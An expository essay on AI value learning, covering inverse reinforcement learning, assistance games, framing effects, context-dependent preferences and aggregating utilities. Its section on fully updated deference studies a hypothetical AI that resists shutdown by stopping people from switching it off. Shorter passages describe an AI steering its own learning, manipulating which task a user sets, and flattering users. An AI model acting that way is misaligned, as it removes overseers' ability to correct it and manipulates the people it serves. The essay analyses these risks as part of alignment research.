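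Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take it as well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Other researchers had tried to improve the models, either by adding detail by hand or by learning them from data. Skalse and Abate instead asked how wrong a model can be before the inferred preferences are wrong too. This is a sensible engineering question, since no model of a person will be exact, but answering it for a real case still requires some idea of how the person departs from the model.

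An AI that assumes the wrong model of how a person makes decisions would not necessarily notice the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of error from an ordinary failure to fit the data. The method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it might not be the one the person has. In the case of the man and his snooze button, the AI would report that he clearly prefers to stay in bed.

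Even a correct model leaves some ambiguity. The same paper notes that behaviour stays the same under "potential-based shaping", a way of changing the rewards that cancels out over a whole course of action. Suppose a woman walks from home to the office, sometimes past a bakery, and we assign home a value of 0, the bakery 5 and the office 2. For each stage of her walk, we add to her reward the value of the place she reaches minus the value of the place she left. Going by the bakery adds 5 and then −3, and going straight to the office adds 2, so the total is the same and the additions don't affect her choice of route. An AI that watches her walk to work therefore can't tell whether reaching the bakery is worth an extra 5 to her. This is harmless as long as she always ends up at the office, but it would matter if the AI arranged for her to spend the day at the bakery.

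Estimating preferences and mistakes together can nevertheless work when the range of possibilities is narrow. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by instructing language models to adopt personas with particular priorities in strategic games, then estimating from their play both what each valued and how its values translated into choices. The joint estimate predicted choices outside the fitted data better than a method that assumed optimal planning, and estimates from one game had some predictive value in others. The estimates matched the personas' intended priorities in broad terms, though the exact weights varied from game to game.

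This is encouraging, and it doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong. Researchers who describe preferences and mistakes with a limited set of parameters have already excluded most of the strange explanations, and they can then use the data to choose among the rest. Better prediction can't justify that exclusion, because a model in which the agent wants the opposite of what it pursues would predict the same choices. The experimenters could also roughly check their answers because they had written the personas, whereas an AI has no written instructions for Ben to check its answers against.

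### Asking people, and looking inside them

Another reply is that the AI should listen to what Ben says. If he complains every morning that he hates the radio and only switches it on from habit, the anti-rational explanation begins to look better than the rational one. Stated preferences help a great deal in practice, but speaking is also behavior, so Ben's complaints are already part of his policy π and the theorem applies to them too. To learn from them, the AI has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

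The assumption that people's choices show what they want is reasonable for simple choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, but less reliable elsewhere. Suppose a smoker says he wants to quit but buys a packet every day. If his words show what he wants, the purchases are a mistake, and the AI should hide his cigarettes. If the purchases show what he wants, he would rather keep smoking and says otherwise to please his doctor. Observing more of what he says and does won't settle which interpretation is right. People's answers can also change with the order of the questions, so even an AI that always trusted what people say would need a rule for choosing between their answers.

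The AI might also examine the reasoning that produces a person's behaviour. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and must call or fold. Only one pair of cards would give her opponent Bob a better hand, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but she makes the same move. If the AI could read her reasoning, it could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her chances of winning are good or when they are poor.

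The example also shows that the AI needs to know what Alice believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the study of ambiguous rewards to the agent's whole model of the world, including how its different parts affect one another. It works out the range of actions an AI agent might take in new circumstances, given the world models an observer can't rule out. An AI could be similarly cautious with people and act only where all the plausible interpretations of their behaviour agree. But it would still need a way to decide which interpretations are plausible, since an anti-rational interpretation disagrees with the rational one about nearly everything.

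Inspection has a similar limit. It works for Alice because the steps of her imaginary program have helpful names, such as one for estimating the cards. Mindermann and Armstrong warn that the names in a program may not mean what they seem to mean. A brain has no such labels, so someone would have to decide which pattern of activity is a wish, which is a belief and which is a passing temptation.

### Staying uncertain about what people want

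Perhaps the AI needn't choose a single explanation at all. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that keeps a probability distribution over many utility functions and revises it as evidence arrives. In simplified notation, it chooses the action

a* = argmax_a Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a possible future, recorded as everything the agent does and observes, and P(h | a) is the probability of h if the agent takes action a. U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything the agent observes in h.

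The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or her workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to her wanting the sandwich at home, and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to her home has an expected value of 0.6. Telephoning first to ask where she wants it has an expected value of 0.9, because the delay subtracts 0.1. So the drone telephones, though nobody programmed it to ask questions.

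Learning has value for such an agent, which is an advantage over one that acts on its first guess. But the formula takes P(U | h) as given. To know how much a telephone call should change its beliefs, the drone still needs an error model that relates what people say to what they want. Multiplying by a probability therefore does not solve the Mindermann–Armstrong problem. If two utility functions, with suitable planners, predict the evidence equally well, the evidence will not change their relative odds, and the agent will keep whatever odds its designers gave it. Such an agent may also have reasons to steer its own learning, as Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection*.

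Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the person as a player alongside the robot. In their assistance game, the two share the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn the function and the human a reason to teach it. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, leads a research centre at Berkeley that has made this its main approach to AI safety.

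In one example, a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot starts with no view about it. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot alone makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected her to choose this way would conclude from two staples that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she likes them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

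A good teacher therefore doesn't behave as standard inverse reinforcement learning expects. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots learned better from demonstrations chosen for teaching than from expert demonstrations. But a robot has to know which kind it is watching. If the woman made her paperclip absent-mindedly and the robot treats it as a lesson, the robot will misread her. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way of solving these games without assuming that the human is rational. Designers can then use a more realistic model of her behavior, but they still have to supply that model themselves.

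### What happens when the AI has finished learning

Supporters of assistance games expect an AI that is uncertain about what people want to accept correction. Suppose it is considering a plan that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to people. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it announces the plan and lets people switch it off when the plan is bad, the average rises to 5, because the outcome is worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. So the AI has a reason to let people control the off switch, as long as they are good judges of the plan.

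Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which sets out the objection from Yudkowsky's side, argues that this reason eventually disappears. Suppose the AI thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability, and each is worthless to people who want the other. If it makes half of each, it gets half the possible value. If it lets people switch it off and pursue their own aims, they might achieve 70% of what is possible, so letting them is better than making half of each. But the AI can get nearly 100% by preventing them from switching it off, finding out what they want, and then doing the job itself. An AI that foresees this will resist from the beginning. Once it has learned everything it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and behaves as if it had a fixed utility function.

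The two sides agree on the mathematics of that last step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved a version of it themselves. In their game, once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

An AI that no longer defers is a problem mainly if it has learned the wrong utility function by then. Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely that is, in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero at the start. Even if they had left out the true utility function, he thought people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts, as long as the AI considered one that served them 99.9% as well. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence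 when it expects that more wouldn't be worth gathering, which may happen long before it is certain. He expected that the AI's average over possible utility functions would still be far from what people value at that point, for any rule that anyone currently knows how to write down.

The blog's author thought the key question was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody could correct. Mindermann and Armstrong's result supports Yudkowsky on this point. Giving the true utility function some initial probability keeps it among the candidates, but the evidence will favour it only if the model of human error is roughly right. The result doesn't show that the average would be disastrous, though, and Russell's optimism would be reasonable with a good error model.

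### How well language models guess what people want

These arguments concern ideal reasoners with unlimited data. Current language models have to work with a few conversations, and recent tests measure how well they infer preferences from them. *CUPID* (2025) gives a model eight earlier sessions between a user and an assistant, followed by a new request. The model has to infer which of the user's preferences applies to the request. That preference depends on the context, and the user has revealed it in more than one of the earlier sessions. *CUPID* scores answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the right answer that the model found. A perfect score is 100%.

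No model exceeded 60%, and most scored below 50%. Some models answered too vaguely, some invented preferences, and others relied on common sense or the wording of the request without using the earlier sessions. When the researchers supplied only the sessions with the same context as the new request, scores rose by about 20 to 30 points, so much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant evidence. The researchers expected worse results in realistic settings, where the history would be longer and messier, but models newer than those of August 2025 may well do better.

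*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models can discover a user's unstated preferences during a conversation and use them in their replies. Models generally could, but their success varied considerably across the three tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and judged the results, so the test measures how well one language model can draw out another's preferences. Real users may be less consistent, or may not know what they want until they see it.

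Both tests need a correct answer for scoring. *CUPID* compares each reply with a target preference, which doesn't account for a user who asks for one thing but would be happier with another. A high score would show that a model can find preferences that people have expressed clearly enough, but not that it can tell a preference from a bad habit.

### Where an error model could come from

Language models may still be useful here, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing about why people do things. *From Weights to Words* (2026) addresses the problem that two options can differ in thousands of ways at once, so a choice between them reveals little about which difference mattered. It finds that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice. It uses this ability to reduce the possible reasons to a small number of dimensions, each with a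 plain-language label that people can read and check.

A model with this background would probably give little weight to the idea that Ben hates music and always acts against his own wishes, because it was trained on so many accounts of people like Ben. Such training looks like a practical source of the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong asked for, so programmers needn't write the error model m line by line. Armstrong's later attempt to assemble a person's values from partial preferences also starts with assumptions of this sort.

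But an AI can learn m from people only after someone has decided that people's judgements about one another's mistakes are the right evidence, and has chosen whose judgements to use. The smoker's doctor and his drinking companions may explain his smoking differently, and no further record of it will show which of them is right. So behaviour alone can't determine m, and someone has to supply its starting point before data can fill in the details.

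Russell would not regard this as a defeat. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he objected to the complaint that learning values just moves the problem up a level. He argued that a programmer who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write an algorithm that finds it, and nobody would dismiss that as moving the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, while checking the AI's answer about what Ben wants would require already knowing which of his mornings were mistakes.

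Opinions about what counts as a mistake also change. A nineteenth-century AI that learned m from respectable opinion might have treated a woman's wish to become a doctor as a nervous complaint and inferred that she really wanted to stay at home. If its designers had fixed m permanently, it would have kept overruling such women long after most people stopped agreeing with it. Letting m follow opinion would have meant that the inference process itself changed over time.

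## Preferences that depend on the context

An AI with a good error model could account for a person's habits and slips. But people also choose differently in different situations without any obvious slip, so the AI has to decide which situation's choices to trust, which means choosing c in the formula for U(x). This decision matters most if people's choices shift even when the outcomes stay the same, a possibility psychologists have tested in simple experiments.

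### Same outcomes, different choices

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used a short classroom questionnaire to ask students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

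Each student answered only one version, so the experiment didn't show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the students' preferences had been fixed, the percentages would have been about the same in both groups. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, the wording must have determined the answer for at least half of the students.

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, which the wording changes, and because each further gain or loss affects them less. Saving 200 people seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain programme looks better than the gamble. But losing 400 people seems more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better when the outcomes are described as losses. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

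The effect has replicated well, though it is probably smaller than it first appeared. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the experiment as part of a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. The effect was one of ten, out of thirteen, that replicated consistently. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a page in an online atlas of replications, gives the effect size as d = 0.60, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The original percentages give a d of about 1.15. A d of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of very roughly 30 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 50 in 1981.

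David Mandel suggested that the effect came from imprecise language. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has a good reason to choose that programme. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this with a replication and reported in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the effect survived precise wording.

The kind of answer people have to give can also reverse their preferences. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

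In their first experiment, 173 male students chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet if they owned it. Of these students, 127 (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet over it. They rated the strength of their preferences at about 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as high when they reversed themselves, so they weren't indifferent between the bets. The last two columns of the table follow from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic published.

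| Experiment | People | Price they named | Stakes | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest to sell | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest to buy | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest to sell | Real money | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times that people chose the bet in question. Carelessness alone would produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. They found the same pattern among casino patrons in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, an extended replication in Las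 Vegas.

An AI that watched one of these gamblers choose between the bets would give him the safe bet, while an AI that asked him to price them would give him the long shot. More data of the same kind would make each AI more confident without resolving the disagreement.

An option that nobody wants can also change which of the others people choose. Suppose a woman is equally likely to rent a small flat near her work or a large one far away. The rental agent then shows her another flat near her work, which is even smaller than the first and costs more. She has no reason to take it, but it makes the first small flat look like a bargain, and she becomes twice as likely to rent that flat as the large one. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect.

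The noisy-choice model can't account for this, because the odds it gives for the small flat over the large one don't depend on what else is on offer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this property by its usual name, independence of irrelevant alternatives. An AI using the model would have to conclude that the woman's utilities, or her consistency, had changed when the agent showed her a flat she didn't want.

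### Wanting an umbrella when it rains

Context-dependent preferences are often harmless. A man who wants an umbrella when it rains but not when it's dry hasn't changed his mind about umbrellas. His utilities might be 8 for carrying one in the rain, 2 for getting wet, 4 for carrying one on a dry day and 6 for walking with his hands free. A single utility function can assign all four values if it applies to complete situations rather than to umbrellas. The same is true of Ben's wish for silence after a night shift.

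This explanation doesn't work for the disease problem, because the complete situations are identical. With either wording, the certain programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead. A defender could still treat the wording as part of the context and write the utility function as u(x; c), with one set of numbers for the context "described as lives saved" and another for "described as deaths". The same rule then applies in every context and only its inputs differ, which is what defenders wanted.

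But if any difference of context may change the numbers, we can always find numbers that fit whatever a person does, as we could for Ben and his radio. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A reasonable explanation is that he likes apples more, but a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases fits just as well. We can't use that function to predict what he will buy tomorrow, since tomorrow is a new context. An AI that allowed every such function could never find a person inconsistent or learn anything from one situation about the next.

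We therefore need to limit which differences count. A natural principle, which philosophers have defended, is to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference could make it reasonable to prefer one of them. Rain counts as a difference because people have good reason to stay dry. The difference between "200 saved" and "400 dead" doesn't count if both descriptions convey the same facts.

This principle answers part of the moving-target objection. In the cookie example, Alice's standing relative to Bob was at stake when they had to divide one cookie, but not when the AI baked for each of them separately. If her standing counts as part of the outcome, her preferences are the same in both cases, and the cases differ because only the first threatens her standing.

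But someone has to judge which reasons are good, and people disagree about that. In another of the 1981 problems, people say whether they would travel to a different branch of a shop to save some money. A later replication with 7,228 participants, which FORRT also records, found that 49% would go when the discount was on a cheap item and 32% when it was on a costly one. The trip and the saving are the same in both cases, so an economist would probably call this a mistake. A shopper might answer that she enjoys a bargain, and that a few dollars off a cheap item is a much better bargain than a few dollars off an expensive one. If her enjoyment counts, her behaviour is sensible. The choices don't show who is right, so a programmer who decides the question adds a view about what people may reasonably enjoy.

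### Two ways of taking the context out

Economists have the same difficulty when they judge policies by what people choose. Some of them have proposed rules that use the choices from every context without deciding which context is right. A generous rule keeps every option that the person would choose in at least one context:

K(A) = {x ∈ A : she chooses x from A in some context c}

Here A is the set of available options and K(A) is the set of options that survive. In the disease problem, K(A) contains both programmes for someone who would follow the wording either way.

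A stricter rule compares options in pairs, ranking x above y only if she never chooses y in an admissible context where both are available. A context is admissible unless we have excluded it, for example because she was drunk or had false information.

Suppose Ann orders lunch through an app, and her ranking of three dishes depends on what the app shows her.

| Context | Ann's ranking, best first |
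|---|---|
| The app opens with a note on healthy eating | Soup, curry, pizza |
| The app opens with photographs of the food | Curry, soup, pizza |
| She orders late, after a bad morning | Pizza, curry, soup |

If only the health note and the photographs are admissible, the pairwise rule ranks soup and curry above pizza, since Ann never chooses pizza when either is available. It doesn't rank soup against curry, because she chooses soup when she sees the health note and curry when she sees the photographs. If the late order is also admissible, the rule ranks no pair, because Ann chooses pizza over both other dishes in that context and rejects it in the other two.

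The two rules can also disagree. Suppose the health note and the late order are the only admissible contexts. Ann would choose soup in one and pizza in the other, so the generous rule drops curry from the menu. But curry is her second choice in both, and an AI that didn't know what mood she was in might sensibly order it. The pairwise rule gives no reason to drop curry, but no reason to order it either.

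A gap in the ranking is different from indifference. If Ann were exactly indifferent between soup and curry, adding a bread roll to the soup would make her prefer the soup. With a gap, she may always prefer soup with a roll to plain soup and still have no settled preference between soup with a roll and curry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people have such gaps in serious matters too. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. His difficulty doesn't come from how the options are worded, and he may never find a common measure for them.

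The AI could apply either rule forever without changing it, so both meet the requirement for a fixed procedure. But U(x) must assign a number to every outcome, and a gap doesn't provide one. The AI could leave things as they are whenever it finds a gap, though in an epidemic doing nothing would also be a decision. It could ask people what they prefer, but the wording of the question could affect their answers.

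The number of gaps depends on which contexts the designers admit. If they admit very few, Ann's ranking is nearly complete, and their choice of contexts largely determines it. If they admit every context that a powerful AI could bring about, very little of her ranking is likely to remain, because a persuasive enough speaker could probably talk her out of almost any preference, if only for an hour.

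### Looking for a preference underneath

Another approach fills the gaps by working out what a person would choose if she had all the relevant information, paid full attention and reasoned correctly. Economists call this preference purification. It treats the effects of context as errors, so it depends entirely on the error model.

Tversky and Kahneman's gambling problems include a case where it works well. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. But in total, the popular combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance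 of losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. When a different group of 86 people saw the totals, all of them chose the better combination.

In this case, we have a good reason to trust the choices people make when they see the totals over their original ones. The totals add no new facts, they make the comparison easier, and people who see them agree. The original choices reflect people's difficulty with arithmetic, so an AI shouldn't follow them.

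Critics of purification reply that most cases aren't like this. They argue that it assumes a rational chooser inside each person, with settled preferences that psychology distorts. Suppose a woman in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She knows what both desserts are and has made no mistake in reasoning, so there is no error to correct, and she may have no settled preference between them. Psychologists can explain both choices without assuming that either reveals what she "really" wants.

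Defenders answer that they don't need an inner chooser. People ordinarily ask what someone would have done if she had read a contract properly, and the question often has a clear answer. When it doesn't, purification can leave her preference undefined.

Each side seems right about its own examples, so purification solves only part of the problem. It corrects mistakes that people recognise once they see them, like the one about the gambles. But when people's preferences change depending on whether they read about lives saved or deaths, purification can't settle which preference to use unless one of them rests on a mistake. The students who read about deaths weren't obviously more confused than those who read about lives saved.

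Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing between contexts without a list of errors, by using models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention, an idea called resource rationality. An AI with such a model would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, and it would favour a considered order for lunch over one made after a bad morning. But in the real-money experiment with the bets, the 14 men still priced the long shot higher more than half of the times they had chosen the safe bet, even after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Thinking for longer may not make a person's answers consistent if the question keeps drawing her attention to the prize.

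### Learning values instead of choices

If people often work out their preferences on the spot, an AI might do better to learn what they base them on. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that preferences are a poor definition of values because they treat the person as a black box. He describes a test in which children point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five. A simple reading of their choices is that they prefer fewer treats, but the children would presumably disagree.

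A black box is also little help when the world changes. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above his land, without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have let him sue every airline that flew over it. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost very little and it made air travel possible. An AI that knew that people preferred unlimited ownership, but not why, couldn't have worked out that the change would seem acceptable.

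Sotala bases his own definition on reinforcement learning, where the "value" of a situation is the reward an agent can expect to obtain from there. A person groups situations that have led to rewards into a concept, such as home or friendship. The concept then acquires a good or bad feeling, which Sotala calls affect, and the person comes to care about it for its own sake. On this account, human values are concepts that carry such feelings.

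In Sotala's account, the feelings attached to concepts depend on the context. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats that lack salt want it even before they have tasted it in that condition. A person out alone at night starts to sort the streets into safe and dangerous, and a familiar route becomes unpleasant. Sotala treats such shifts as evidence for his account, since a feeling that guides behaviour should respond to hunger and danger. An AI could learn a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use them to predict what she would want in new situations.

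This gives the proposal's defender a clear example of a fixed rule whose output varies, and it handles the umbrella, the night shift and the dark street. It does less well with the disease problem. "400 people will die" probably produces a worse feeling than "200 people will be saved", so a definition based on feelings also depends on the wording. When a person's feelings conflict, Sotala would have the AI predict how she would reason to a decision. He accepts that she might reach different conclusions depending on which dilemma she considered first, so the order of the dilemmas is another part of the context that has to be chosen.

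Sotala also acknowledges that his account isn't specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, as when a drug addict wants to stop but keeps using. He gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

### A role to fill

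Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving up preferences as the target altogether. They think an AI should meet the standards that suit its social role, just as people expect doctors and translators to, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. A narrow system would follow the standards of its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance. The assistant would not assume that it knows what a person wants or that her wishes in one context carry over to another. It would help her think about a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, and it would refuse to help her harm others.

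Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support this with an observation about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the model rates highly. Developers usually describe the result as alignment with human preferences, but the raters are often judging how well an answer follows instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than what they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the method already teaches standards, and that the ratings are evidence of what those standards require. The ratings still partly reflect the situations in which people gave them, though this is hard to see once a developer has pooled them.

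The role-based approach has a practical advantage in the disease problem. An AI that maximises preferences has to decide whether the "lives saved" answer or the "deaths" answer is the true one. An AI adviser to a health minister can leave that question open and do what a good human adviser would, which is to give both descriptions, say that they are equivalent, and let the minister decide. The adviser has then done the job properly, even if the minister's preference is still unsettled.

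Their other argument concerns the AI's motives. Suppose designers give an assistant a reward R(s, c), where s is the state of the world and c is the task the user has set. The assistant adds up its rewards over the day. If an hour of proofreading earns it 10 and an hour of tax advice earns it 4, it gains by steering the user towards proofreading. It may serve the user well within each task, but it has a reason to influence which task she sets.

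Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that gaps in the assistant's preferences could prevent this. The assistant would rank outcomes only within a fixed schedule of tasks, with no preference between schedules. It would then do its best at the tax return without caring whether the user had asked for proofreading instead. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build in such gaps at scale.

A defender of preferences can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single score is adequate for tasks like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For a wider range of tasks, an AI could learn a separate model of each value and weight the values differently in each context. It could also aim at what a person would want if she were better informed, which would correct for preferences that rest on false beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these partial solutions,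 because better information won't resolve a conflict between two contexts if the person isn't mistaken in either.

The best reply is probably that people also have preferences about how an AI should treat them. Most people would rather have an adviser who gives both descriptions of an epidemic than one who picks the description that will get the answer the adviser wants. If so, the ideal of a good assistant summarizes what people want from assistants, and the AI can learn it like any other preference. Even the refusal to harm others may follow, since the potential victims have preferences too. This reply treats the assistant's role as a meta-preference, a preference about how the AI should interpret and act on one's other preferences.

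The two views still disagree about what an AI should do when people's preferences about its role are bad or unstable. If most users came to prefer an assistant that flattered them, an AI aiming at their preferences would flatter them, while an AI with a professional standard could refuse. This is an advantage of the role-based view, but only if the standard is good. The people who negotiate the standard will also be choosing between options that someone has described, so they may accept one wording and reject another with the same meaning.

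The role-based view also fits some systems better than others. People have a fair idea of what a good adviser or assistant does because they have long experience of both, but they have no experience of a machine that manages all the matter in a solar system, which was one of Yudkowsky's original cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not build such a machine. They want many AI systems with different roles, each under standards that the people concerned have agreed to. Those who expect a single very powerful AI anyway have no existing role to copy, and they would still have to say whose preferences it should serve and in which context it should infer them.

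## Weighting and averaging different people

Even if an AI had found a reliable utility function for each person, it would still have to combine them into a single ranking of outcomes, a step known as aggregation. In the formula for U(x), this means choosing the weights w_d and which people to include in the sum.

For example, a town might have one empty site and three proposals for it. The table shows how three residents value the proposals, with each person's worst option set to 0 and best to 1, much as Hibbard's limits do.

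| Resident | Park | Housing | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | **2** | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The park wins by 2 to 1.9. An AI given only each resident's ranking of the options couldn't have worked out these totals. The rankings would show that Chloe puts the park first, but not that she would be almost as happy with housing. If she valued housing at 0.1 instead of 0.9, her ranking would be the same, but housing's total would fall to 1.1.

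### Why rankings aren't enough

Majority voting can also fail to combine individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose one voter ranks three options, from best to worst, as park, housing, factory. A second ranks them housing, factory, park, and a third ranks them factory, park, housing. Two of the three voters prefer the park to housing, two prefer housing to the factory, and two prefer the factory to the park, so every option loses to another by majority vote.

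In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every other rule based on rankings also fails at least one of four reasonable conditions. The rule must turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, so that opinions about the factory can't affect the choice between the park and housing. And nobody can be a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

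Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI, thought that an AI might escape this result. He notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Arrow assumed one person's preferences can't be compared with another's. He also blames a need for incentive compatibility, which means that voters do best by voting honestly, but that is the subject of a different theorem, Gibbard–Satterthwaite. As with the apples, many sets of numbers fit Ben's choices equally well, so the AI needs a reason for using one of them before it can compare his utilities with Ana's and add them together.

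### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Applied to an AI, the theorem has three assumptions. First, each person's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory. Roughly, this means that she can compare any two gambles, her preferences aren't circular, adding the same chance of something else to both gambles doesn't reverse her preference, and no outcome is so good or bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Second, the AI's preferences obey the same rules. Third, the AI follows the Pareto principle, which means that it prefers one gamble to another if the first is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

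It follows that the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

U(x) = Σ_d w_d · u_d(x)

Every weight w_d is positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the reasoning with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana is worth 1 to each of them and a coconut 0. Suppose Ann values an apple at 0.6, meaning she would be equally happy with an apple or with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Bob values a strawberry at 0.8. On the AI's own scale, a banana for each of them is worth 1 and a coconut for each is worth 0.

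Let w be the AI's value for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v its value for giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's preferences matter, so the AI must value an apple for Ann as she does, the same as a 60% chance of a banana. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob are therefore worth 0.6w. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann are worth 0.8v.

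Now suppose the AI can toss one of two coins. With the first coin, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. With the second coin, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Each of them has a 50% chance of the better fruit with either coin, so neither cares which one the AI tosses, and the AI must be indifferent too. If x is the value of giving both of them the better fruit, then x/2 = 0.6w/2 + 0.8v/2, so x = 0.6w + 0.8v.

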